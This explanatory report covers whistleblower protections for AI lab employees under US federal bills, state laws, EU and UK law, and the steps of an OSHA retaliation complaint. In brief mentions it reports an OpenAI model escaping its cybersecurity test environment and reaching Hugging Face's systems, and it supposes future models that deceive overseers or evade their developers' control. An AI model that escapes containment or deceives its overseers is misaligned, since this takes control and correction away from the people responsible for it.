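# Whistleblower complaints by AI lab employees: lawyers, withdrawal and costs

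## From a safety warning to a retaliation complaint

A whistleblower is someone who reports a danger or a breach of law at the organisation they work for, to a superior or an outside authority. Employers sometimes punish whistleblowers, and many countries have laws against this. In the United States, Congress has written separate protections for different industries rather than a single law. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, enforces more than twenty of these protections, including ones for airlines, nuclear power, railroads, securities and food safety.

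Congress wrote none of the existing whistleblower laws for AI companies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) traces the concern about protecting AI whistleblowers to two events in 2024. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter claiming a "right to warn" about advanced AI. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company says it dismissed her for unrelated reasons, which she disputes. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill before the US Congress, would let AI workers complain to the Labor Department about retaliation.

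### The danger and the punishment

An employee who warns that a system is unsafe is making a disclosure. If the employee then claims that the employer punished them for the warning, that claim is a retaliation complaint, and it often goes to a different body from the one that deals with the danger.

The division between safety and discrimination investigations is clearest in aviation. Under AIR21, the aviation whistleblower statute, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) investigates the safety side of a report, and the Labor Department, through OSHA, investigates the discrimination side. If a mechanic is fired for reporting a cracked part, the FAA looks into the part and OSHA looks into the firing.

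A nuclear power worker can take an allegation of retaliation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Labor Department, or both, according to NRC's *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns*. The commission can take enforcement action against the employer, but it cannot award back pay or give the worker their job back, as the Labor Department can. In *Two Track System for Whistleblowers*, a short explanation from the commission's enforcement office, Schnwartz attributes this to the limits Congress set on the commission's authority.

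California's version for AI is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks when they report concerns to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that those who then suffer retaliation can sue. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in where nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An AI engineer's report may therefore go to an office that can do little about the danger, whereas a mechanic's goes to a regulator with long experience of aircraft.

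The safety warning and the retaliation complaint are separate matters, so an employee can be wrong about the danger and still win the complaint. OSHA generally treats a report as protected if the employee had a reasonable, good-faith belief that a violation had occurred or could occur. A complaint can also fail when the danger is real, if the company dismissed the employee for an unrelated reason. A successful complaint remedies only the employee's own position, for example through an order to pay lost wages, and does not remove the danger.

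Besides dismissal, OSHA's examples of retaliation include demotion, cuts in pay or hours, threats, reassignment that hurts someone's chances of promotion, and blacklisting, which means deliberately interfering with a person's ability to find other work. Blacklisting is probably a bigger worry in frontier AI than in most fields, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models and the people who test those models have few other places to work.

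### An invented engineer

In a hypothetical case, an evaluation engineer at a frontier AI company earns $300,000 a year testing models for dangerous abilities before release. Some tests involve prompting a model to attack computer systems, so the test environment must have no internet connection. The engineer finds that it has one and tells a supervisor in writing. Six weeks later, the company dismisses the engineer, citing poor performance.

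The engineer and the company are invented, but Sayidali and colleagues describe a real incident with a similar danger. In 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper finds it unclear whether an employee who had seen this coming and told the government would have had any protection.

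For the six weeks after the warning, the hypothetical engineer has made a disclosure but has no retaliation to complain about, unless the company has already threatened or demoted the engineer. The law gives the engineer a claim after the dismissal but does not prevent it. The FAA tells aviation workers plainly that the protection applies only after discrimination has happened, and that submitting a complaint gives them no special status that the company must honour.

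To uphold such a claim, OSHA has to find that the employee did something protected by a statute it enforces, that the employer knew or suspected this, that the employer took adverse action, and that the protected activity caused that action. The engineer's written message shows that the company knew about the warning, and dismissal is an adverse action. The two sides would probably dispute the cause, with the company citing its performance reviews and the engineer citing the six weeks between the warning and the dismissal. The engineer would also have to show that a statute protects this particular warning, which is doubtful for a federal complaint because Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI workers.

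An aviation worker also has a deadline of 90 days from learning of the retaliation to file a complaint, and OSHA may reject anything later. If the engineer gave the warning on 1 March and was dismissed on 12 April, the last day to file under the aviation limit would be 11 July. That is not long for someone who has just lost a job, may never have spoken to an employment lawyer and has to work out which of several laws might apply.

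A real dispute with some of the same features reached a California state court in June 2026. Devin Kim, an early engineer at Elon Musk's xAI who had risen to a leadership position, alleges that the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was to give the company's leadership a presentation on AI safety. Claims Journal carried the Reuters report as *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). These are one side's allegations, and neither xAI nor its parent SpaceX immediately responded to Reuters. Kim went to court more than eight months after the dismissal, when a 90-day limit would already have expired.

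### Complaining to an agency, or suing

An administrative complaint goes to a government agency and is easy to file. OSHA accepts complaints by post, fax, telephone or online form, or in person, according to its *What to Expect During a Whistleblower Investigation*. Neither side needs a lawyer. If the allegation is sufficient, OSHA assigns an investigator who represents neither party. The investigator asks the company for a written defence, lets each side respond to the other, and recommends an outcome to a supervisor. OSHA then issues its findings. Under most of its statutes, an employee or employer who objects can have an administrative law judge, who also belongs to the Labor Department, hear the case from the beginning.

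In a lawsuit, no public investigator gathers the evidence. The employee, in practice through a lawyer, has to file the claim in court, obtain the company's documents and prove the case while the company's lawyers contest it.

An administrative complaint becomes more like a lawsuit as it goes on. The Department of Labor says its hearings proceed much like any lawsuit, with motions, witnesses and discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. It tells employees who reach a hearing that they would do well to find an experienced whistleblower lawyer, but it neither appoints nor recommends one. Some statutes also let the employee move to federal court if the Department has issued no final order within 180 or 210 days.

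### Four decisions

Suppose the invented engineer has found a law that seems to apply and still has time to use it. Four decisions follow:

- Whom to consult. The engineer needs a lawyer who knows whistleblower law and will take the case on terms that an unemployed person can manage. The lawyer needs to see what happened, and much of what happened is in confidential technical material.
- Whether to continue. The engineer may find a new job, run short of money or simply tire of the case, and can then ask to end the complaint before anyone decides it. That request is a withdrawal.
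- What ending the case would cost. Stopping might mean giving up a strong claim for nothing, or giving it up for a payment with conditions attached.
- Who pays. Somebody has to cover the engineer's lawyer, and the engineer needs to know whether losing would also mean paying the company's.

A settlement is an agreement between the two sides to end a case, typically for money. They can settle at any point in OSHA's investigation, with help from OSHA's mediation programme or the investigator. They can also negotiate privately, but OSHA must then approve the result.

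In return for its money, the company will usually want a release of claims, which is the employee's promise not to pursue certain claims against it. The release might cover only the retaliation complaint, or it might cover every claim arising from the job, in which case the engineer could sign away a dispute over a bonus or shares without thinking about it.

If a judge dismisses a complaint "with prejudice", the employee cannot bring the same claim again. A dismissal "without prejudice" does not itself prevent a second attempt, though an expired deadline still might. A release in a settlement agreement can have much the same effect as a dismissal with prejudice, but it is a contract, which the company enforces by pointing to the employee's signature. An engineer who reads "without prejudice" on the judge's order and forgets the release could wrongly believe that the claim can still be brought.

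Under the American rule, each side in a US lawsuit pays its own lawyers, whoever wins, unless a statute or contract provides otherwise. The US Supreme Court called this a "bedrock principle" in *Baker Botts v. ASARCO*, a 2015 bankruptcy case. An engineer who loses doesn't have to pay the company's legal bill, but an engineer who wins can lose much of the award to legal fees. If the invented engineer proves the whole case, recovers one year's pay of $300,000, and owes the lawyer $200,000 (a round figure chosen only for the arithmetic), the engineer keeps a third of the money.

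On those terms, many sound complaints would not be worth bringing, so legislators often write an exception into whistleblower statutes, called one-way fee-shifting. An employer that loses pays the employee's lawyer, but an employee who loses ordinarily does not pay the employer's. This helps only employees who win, and it does not provide the money an employee needs during the case.

### Money and time

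The invented engineer earns $25,000 a month, and the pay stops on the day of the dismissal. The Department of Labor says a decision typically comes about six months after an administrative law judge is assigned, though some complex cases take a year or more. OSHA's investigation comes before that and has no fixed length. If it also took six months, the engineer would have gone without $300,000 in pay by the time the judge ruled, and the losing side could still ask for a review. A new job would reduce the loss, if another employer would hire someone in the middle of such a dispute.

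Waiting costs the company far less. SB 53 counts a developer as large once its annual revenue passes $500 million, and the engineer's salary is 0.06% of that. The company already has lawyers or can easily afford to hire them. It also holds the email archive, performance reviews and access logs, while the engineer probably lost access to all of them on the last day. OSHA tells both parties to keep any relevant emails, messages and personnel files, which is easier for the company to do.

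Public penalties do little to correct this imbalance. According to LawAI, California's Labor Commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation. A company at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much roughly every ten minutes. LawAI expects the fine to have no deterrent effect and considers the employee's own lawsuit more promising, since it can bring damages and a court order against the company. But that deterrent depends on whether an individual without a salary can start a case and keep it going. A company that expects the engineer to run out of money in four months has little reason to offer a large settlement in the second month. Rules on deadlines, delay and legal fees largely determine whether that expectation is right.

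Companies face pressure from publicity as well as money. OpenAI backed down over Kokotajlo's equity after press coverage. Kim filed his suit three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing. Labor Department hearings are open to the public, and the department publishes its decisions online, so a company with something to hide may pay to avoid a hearing. The engineer also has reasons to avoid one, since the next employer can read the decision.

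## Which laws and bills cover AI lab employees

The hypothetical engineer's protection depends first on where the engineer works. New York law probably protects a warning about a test environment that was not isolated. California law may protect it if the facts fit one of two statutes. As of early December 2026, no federal law specifically protected AI whistleblowers.

Federal statutes on other subjects sometimes cover AI lab employees. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) suggests the False Claims Act for cases such as "AI washing", where a company overstates the AI in its products. Under that act, a private person can sue over fraud on the government's behalf and may receive part of the money recovered. The engineer warned about an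 open internet connection and did not allege fraud, so neither statute helps much unless the company had assured investors or a government customer that its tests ran in isolation.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays such a person for work. This includes employers of any size, whether or not they develop AI, so a hospital that only uses a diagnostic model would have the same duties as a frontier lab.

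A disclosure counts if it concerns an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or near the state of the art. For example, someone might steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

An AI violation can be either of two things:

- a breach of any federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI
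- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill's danger provision matters most for frontier AI, since few federal laws forbid the things that safety researchers worry about. Sayidali and colleagues call it the bill's defining feature and say it protects employees who disclose a danger. The wording is slightly narrower, because the violation is the company's failure to respond to the danger. The company could argue that nobody had yet failed to respond to anything when the engineer sent the first message. The engineer could reply that the company already knew about the danger, which is why it had an isolation rule, and that running an attack test on a connected system was itself a failure to respond. The engineer's argument seems better, but the wording leaves room for a dispute that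 a simpler definition would avoid.

As with OSHA's existing statutes, the engineer would not have to be right. The bill requires that the person "reasonably believes" the conduct qualifies. This is somewhat stricter than good faith, which Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes as enough, because a sincere belief that no competent engineer would share could fail the bill's test.

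The bill lists the people who may receive a disclosure:

- the appropriate regulatory official or the US Attorney General
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency
- any member or committee of Congress
- the employee's supervisor
- anyone else working for the employer whom the employee reasonably believes has authority to investigate, stop or otherwise address the misconduct.

S. 1792 also protects people who start, assist or testify in an official investigation. Its list of who can receive a protected report doesn't include journalists or the general public, so the bill would not have protected the thirteen people who signed the 2024 "right to warn" letter from retaliation for publishing it. The list may include state officials. Sarbanes-Oxley refers to a "Federal" regulatory or law enforcement agency, but S. 1792 omits the word "Federal", so a report to California's Attorney General would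 probably be protected.

Under the bill, an employee who suffers retaliation would have 90 days to complain to the Labor Department, following the AIR21 procedure for aviation workers. If the Department has issued no final decision within 180 days, and the employee did not cause the delay in bad faith, the employee could take the case to federal court, where either side could have it tried by a jury. The six-year period for claims that Legal 500 mentions applies only to the court action.

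An employee who wins would get their job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include legal costs. The Department or the court could also order any other appropriate remedy. If the hypothetical engineer had been out of work for a year, the doubled back pay would be $600,000 before interest. The bill includes no reward for the disclosure itself, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for people who report securities fraud.

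Under the last clause, no contract, policy or condition of employment can waive or alter these rights. The clause explicitly covers agreements that force a worker into arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute, before seeking relief. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourages people from coming forward, and the clause addresses part of that complaint. A lab could not use such an agreement to defeat a retaliation complaint, but it could still ask employees to sign one, and an employee who has not read the statute may believe the agreement is enforceable.

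### What makes a danger substantial and specific

This phrase comes from the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which uses it for government employees. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have never read it as requiring a catastrophe.

In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a dispute involving the chief of the US Park Police, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that has heard most of these cases, set out how to apply the phrase. The judges said that how likely the harm is and how soon it might come bear on whether a danger is specific, and that how serious the harm would be bears on whether the danger is substantial. A danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify.

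The hypothetical engineer has a strong case under this standard because the connection is open now and the next test, in which the model's task is to attack computers, may run tomorrow. The real breakout that reached Hugging Face also makes it hard to call the harm speculative.

A researcher who warns that the company's model after next might deceive its overseers would find the test much harder to meet. The possible harm is far greater, but it is years away and depends on several uncertain steps. The standard is therefore easier to meet for people who report a fault in a particular system than for people who forecast where the technology is heading, and much of the concern inside frontier labs is about what future systems might do. Courts would not have to follow *Chambers* when interpreting a new AI statute, but they would probably start with it.

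### The bill's progress in Congress

The Senate referred S. 1792 to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee the day Grassley introduced it. In May 2026 BillTrack50 still listed that referral as the last action. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, had by then become the seventh sponsor. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, had written to the committee's chairman in support of the bill.

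In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a measure without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The attempt evidently failed, since Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November. Its article does not give the exact date of the attempt or name an objector.

Grassley had also tried to attach the proposal to the annual defence authorisation bill, which members often use this way because Congress passes one almost every year. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that on 24 June he and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, submitted amendment SA 6115 to S. 4784, the bill for fiscal 2027. The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which means that senators have neither adopted nor rejected it but can call it up later.

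Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment's protections as nearly identical to those in S. 1792, but say it improves on the bill by covering contractors and providing meaningful remedies. S. 1792 as Grassley introduced it already does both. Its definition of a covered individual includes current and former independent contractors, and it provides for reinstatement and double back pay. The amendment's practical advantage comes from the bill it would be attached to.

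The fiscal 2027 defence bill has also moved slowly. The last Senate action BillTrack50 lists came on 23 July, when a motion to begin considering the bill was withdrawn. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still circulating possible language for the final version at the end of November, much of it on chip exports. SA 6115 will become law only if the final version includes it.

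Unless the bill becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026. The bill has had Democratic sponsors from the start, so the loss of the Republican majority need not hurt it, but new committee chairs will decide whether it gets a hearing.

### The Great American AI Act and its successor

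On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of a much larger package, the Great American AI Act. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the draft would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents. It would also override state laws on AI model development for three years.

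The draft had its own whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues rate Grassley's bill as the strongest proposal and consider the draft a substantial step forward only "to an extent". These protections are separate from the subtitle on worker protections in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), which covers layoff notices, employment forecasts and help for workers whose jobs AI may replace.

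The two sponsors then split the draft into separate bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, traces the safety rules to the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which reached the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. The bill would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept independent review. None of those duties protects an employee who reports a problem, and the bill's official summary lists no whistleblower section. The sponsors therefore seem to have left the draft's whistleblower section out of the safety bill, though they could still put it back or add it to another part of the package.

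The federal package might also remove state whistleblower protections for employees in California. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If that means replacing each law as a whole, SB 53's whistleblower rules would be lost, and nothing in the FRONTIER Act would replace them. There is a reasonable argument that the rules would survive. The preemption clause in the June draft was aimed at state laws on how developers build models, and a ban on punishing employees regulates how a company treats its staff. California also placed SB 53's whistleblower rules in its Labor Code, apart from the safety duties. A company defending a retaliation case would still have good reason to argue preemption, and the employee would have to pay a lawyer to respond.

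The risk may be shrinking. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, by the end of November Trahan was reworking the bill to override only state laws less stringent than the federal one. SB 53's whistleblower rules could hardly be less stringent than a federal law that has none. But Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

### California's SB 53

Of these AI-specific measures, only SB 53 has whistleblower rules that already protect employees. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The rules protect "covered employees", whom the Act defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model.

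An engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities fits this definition fairly well. A network administrator who notices the same open connection during routine maintenance probably doesn't, and neither does an independent contractor. The engineer and the administrator could therefore have different rights even if they sent the same message to the same supervisor.

The covered employee must also have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first possibility is that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of these ways:

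- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Sayidali and colleagues criticise the size of this threshold and prefer the federal bill's broader standard. If an escaped model damaged one company's servers, that would be serious, but to meet the threshold the invented engineer would need reasonable grounds to fear a much larger disaster. The threshold concerns risk, so employees don't have to wait for the deaths or the damage, but they do have to estimate the worst plausible outcome of a fault before they know whether it is safe to report it.

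A warning is also protected if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act itself, and the 50-person threshold doesn't apply in this case. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. If the company promises in its framework to isolate cybersecurity tests from the internet, running a test without isolation may break the law as well as the company's own rule. The engineer would do well to read the framework before writing the warning, and to quote it. This protection depends on what the company chooses to promise, so employees have little to cite if the framework is vague.

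SB 53 restricts secrecy agreements more than the federal bill, S. 1792, would. It forbids a frontier developer from adopting or entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, whereas S. 1792 would only stop the contract from taking away the employee's rights. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

A narrow definition makes some sense in a law about catastrophes, since the people who assess those risks are the most likely to foresee them. California's legislators also knew that other employees could rely on an older statute.

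### State laws for every employer

That older statute, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, protects employees in any industry. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information they disclose reveals a violation of a state or federal statute or of a local, state or federal regulation. They can disclose it to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or another employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The disclosure is protected even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it is for people who test models and report what they find. An employee can complain to the state Labor Commissioner or sue.

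Section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who warns about a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 narrows that gap slightly by requiring large developers to follow their frameworks. Any employee who reasonably believes that the company has departed from its framework can now report a violation of a state statute. An employee whom SB 53's own protections leave out, such as a network administrator, may therefore have a claim under section 1102.5.

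New York goes further. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects an employee who discloses, or threatens to disclose, a practice that the employee reasonably believes breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also covers former employees and individual contractors working in the employer's business. The disclosure can go to a supervisor or a public body, which includes legislators, courts, regulators and the police. Before going to a public body, the employee must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, except in cases such as imminent danger. Workers bring retaliation claims in court.

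The hypothetical engineer would have a good case in New York because the message went to a supervisor, the danger was concrete, and the engineer would not have to identify a broken law.

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes safety duties on developers but has no provision against retaliation. It could still help employees indirectly, because section 740 protects them when they report violations of law, which will include breaches of those duties.

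Illinois, like New York, protects employees who report some dangers even when no law has been broken, although Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the exception among states. Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has protected employees who tell a supervisor or government agency about something they believe in good faith poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Lab employees in Illinois can use this general law whether or not SB 315, the state's frontier safety law, gives them any further protection.

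### The European Union

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive, the EU's general whistleblower law, to people who report infringements of the Act. Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026. Someone who reported an infringement before that date had the Directive's protection only if the report also concerned a subject the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

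The EU Whistleblower Directive requires each member state to pass its own law, so the details vary by country. It covers more people than any of the American measures. Besides employees, it protects contractors, job applicants, former staff, trainees, shareholders, board members and people who work for suppliers. To be protected, they must have learned of the breach through work and had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. They can report inside the company or directly to a public authority, and the European Commission's AI Office accepts reports about general-purpose models.

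A person can also go public, but the conditions are tighter. Either the authorities must have failed to act on a report in time, or the person must have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. People who signed an open letter like the one in 2024 could at least argue that they met these conditions.

The Directive protects people who report breaches of law and has no separate category for reports of dangers. This matters less than it would in the United States, because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks and keep those models adequately secure. A warning that a test environment is open to the internet could well describe a breach of those duties.

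A retaliation claim goes to the courts or authorities of the member state concerned. An employee in Paris could use this system, but an engineer fired by a Californian company in San Francisco probably could not, even if the company sells its model in Europe.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no whistleblower law specific to AI. The general rules in the Employment Rights Act 1996 cover AI lab employees there, including those at Google DeepMind's London headquarters. The Act protects workers, including agency staff and many contractors, who make a "protected disclosure". The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, damage to the environment, or a danger to anyone's health or safety.

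Like New York law, British law does not require any illegality in the health and safety category. The danger must be past, present or "likely", which the Employment Appeal Tribunal read in *Kraus v Penna* (2003) as more than a possibility. As with the American standard, the engineer with a faulty test environment could meet this more easily than the researcher with a worrying forecast. But because a cyberattack may do only financial damage, the engineer would also have to connect the open network to someone's health or safety, or find a legal obligation that the company was breaching.

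In the UK, the simplest disclosure is to the employer. Workers can also tell a lawyer, or a regulator on an official list of "prescribed persons" if the matter falls within its responsibilities. There is no single AI regulator, so a worker may have trouble choosing which one to tell. Disclosures to journalists and others must meet stricter conditions. Any part of an agreement that tries to prevent a protected disclosure is void. A worker who suffers retaliation can bring a claim to an employment tribunal.

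### Coverage and status in December 2026

| Law or bill | Who it covers | Disclosures that count | Where a retaliation complaint goes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) | Current and former employees and contractors | AI security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Labor Department, then federal court after 180 days without a decision | Pending; lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it |
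| Defence bill amendment (SA 6115) | Nearly the same as S. 1792, according to Sayidali and colleagues | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Submitted 24 June 2026; not adopted |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | No whistleblower section in the official summary | None listed | None listed | Pending; Trahan is revising it |
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act | Court | In force since January 2026 |
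| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | Violations of law | Labor Commissioner or court | In force |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Court | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | No retaliation provision | None of its own | Section 740 may apply | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
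| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees in any industry | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Court | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 87, with the Whistleblower Directive | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and applicants | Infringements of the AI Act | National courts or authorities | In force together since 2 August 2026 |
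| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers, including agency staff and many contractors | Crimes, breaches of legal obligations, dangers to health or safety, and other listed matters | Employment tribunal | In force |

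## How a Labor Department complaint runs, and how complaints end

If Congress passes S. 1792, the invented engineer's complaint would follow the AIR21 procedure, which Congress created for airline workers in 2000. The bill would also let the engineer move the case to federal court after 180 days, which airline workers cannot do. The statutory time limits suggest that a case will last well under a year, but cases often last much longer. OSHA seldom finds for the employee.

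### Filing and screening

Under OSHA's *Procedures for the Handling of Discrimination Complaints under Section 519* (2003), the rules for AIR21 cases, the engineer has 90 days to file from the day the company gives notice of the dismissal. If the company gave notice on 12 April and kept paying the engineer until the end of the month, the 90 days would still run from 12 April.

A complaint that an employee mistakenly sends to the FAA, or to another agency that cannot grant a remedy, may still count as on time. A complaint to the employer doesn't have the same effect. The National Whistleblower Center asked OSHA to pause the filing deadline while an employee pursues an internal complaint, but OSHA did not adopt the proposal. An engineer who waits three months for the company's own inquiry could therefore lose the federal claim.

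An OSHA investigator first interviews the employee and checks whether the complaint makes an initial showing, or prima facie case. At this stage the engineer needs only some evidence for each element of the claim. The disputed element is the cause of the dismissal, and the six weeks between the warning and the dismissal would probably be enough evidence for it.

The airlines' trade association wanted an additional step, in which the FAA would first decide whether the employee's safety concern involved a violation. OSHA refused and kept the authority to decide whether the employee had done something the law protects. Complaints under an AI statute modelled on AIR21 could therefore go forward without a specialist AI regulator, though OSHA's investigators would have to understand what an isolated test environment is.

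If the complaint fails the initial check, the employee can agree to an administrative closure or refuse it. An employee who agrees gives up any further review, and OSHA does not notify the employer. If the employee refuses, OSHA formally dockets the complaint and immediately dismisses it. The employee can then seek review of the dismissal, but the employer learns of the complaint. Someone who still works at the company, or hopes for a reference from it, might reasonably prefer the closure.

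OSHA does not docket most of the complaints it receives. In fiscal 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, it received 14,125 and docketed 3,352, just under a quarter. Many of the rest concerned matters outside its jurisdiction, and the agency has since changed its online form to direct people with such complaints to the right office.

### The investigation and the findings

After docketing the complaint, OSHA must tell the employer what the employee alleges and summarise the evidence. The employer can send a written defence, meet the investigator and present witness statements. AIR21 allows 60 days from receipt of the complaint for this stage, including the investigation. An employer with very strong evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway can stop the investigation before it properly begins.

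OSHA then issues findings. If it finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, it also issues a preliminary order requiring the employer to reinstate the employee and pay lost earnings, compensatory damages and legal costs. Either side has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing. If neither does, the order becomes final and no court can review it.

An objection suspends every part of the order except preliminary reinstatement, the employee's return to work while the case continues. This is the most valuable thing an employee can win at this stage because it restores their salary, which for the engineer would be $25,000 a month. An employer may still refuse to comply, and courts do not always enforce the order. In *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006), a divided federal appeals court declined to enforce a preliminary reinstatement order under Sarbanes-Oxley. A frontier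 lab would probably fight hard to avoid giving a dismissed engineer access to its unreleased models again.

An employee who is tired of waiting can ask OSHA for expedited case processing. Once the 60 days have passed, OSHA can end the investigation and issue findings on the evidence it already has, according to its *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart*. OSHA may dismiss the complaint if that evidence is thin. But the employee can then take the case to a judge, who will hear it from the beginning, so an employee with good documents may lose little by asking.

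### What each side has to prove

Under AIR21, the employee must show that the protected warning was a contributing factor in the dismissal, though it can be a small one. If the employee does, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee without the warning. This means showing that the claim is highly probable, while the ordinary civil standard requires only that it be more likely than not.

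In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a Sarbanes-Oxley case with the same division of burdens, the US Supreme Court held unanimously that the employee does not also have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. This helps the engineer a good deal, because a warning that the manager held against the engineer counts as a contributing factor even if the manager felt no hostility towards whistleblowers and sincerely thought that someone who delays a release is a poor colleague.

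Suppose that, in the invented case, the engineer missed two deadlines in January, before the warning on 1 March, and that on 5 March the manager complained in a message that the warning had held up a release. The message would probably satisfy the employee's half of the test. The company could point to the missed deadlines, but it would have to show that it *would* have dismissed the engineer over them, not just that it could have. A signed plan from February to end the engineer's employment would be strong evidence for the company. A critical review from late March would be weak evidence, particularly if colleagues who had missed as many deadlines kept their jobs. OSHA's *Whistleblower Investigations Manual* (2022) has a section on testing an employer's defence for pretext, and comparisons with colleagues are an obvious way to do this.

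The choice of standard can decide a close case. Suppose a judge believes an engineer's warning played some part in the dismissal, but thinks there was about an even chance that the company would have dismissed the engineer anyway. The engineer wins under AIR21, because an even chance falls far short of the clear and convincing evidence the company needs. The engineer would lose on the same evidence under a but-for standard, which requires the employee to prove that the dismissal would not have happened without the warning.

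### The hearing and the appeals

OSHA's findings carry no weight with the administrative law judge, but the investigation may still help the employee. *Whistleblower Provisions in More Than 20 Laws*, a guide from the advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), says an employee can request OSHA's investigation materials under the Freedom of Information Act and use them at the hearing. For an engineer who lost access to the company's systems on the day of the dismissal, the company's written answer to OSHA may be one of the first useful documents they get.

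The employee should present all their evidence at this hearing, including proof of lost pay, because the judge decides on that record. AIR21 calls for the hearing to be held "expeditiously" but sets no deadline. The Labor Department has 120 days from the end of the hearing to issue its final order.

Either side can ask the Administrative Review Board to review the judge's decision. The board can affirm, reverse or modify it, or send the case back to the judge. Whoever loses there has 60 days to take the case to a federal court of appeals, either where the violation happened or where the employee lived at the time. The Department of Labor reports that over the past ten years federal courts have upheld more than 95% of the board decisions they reviewed.

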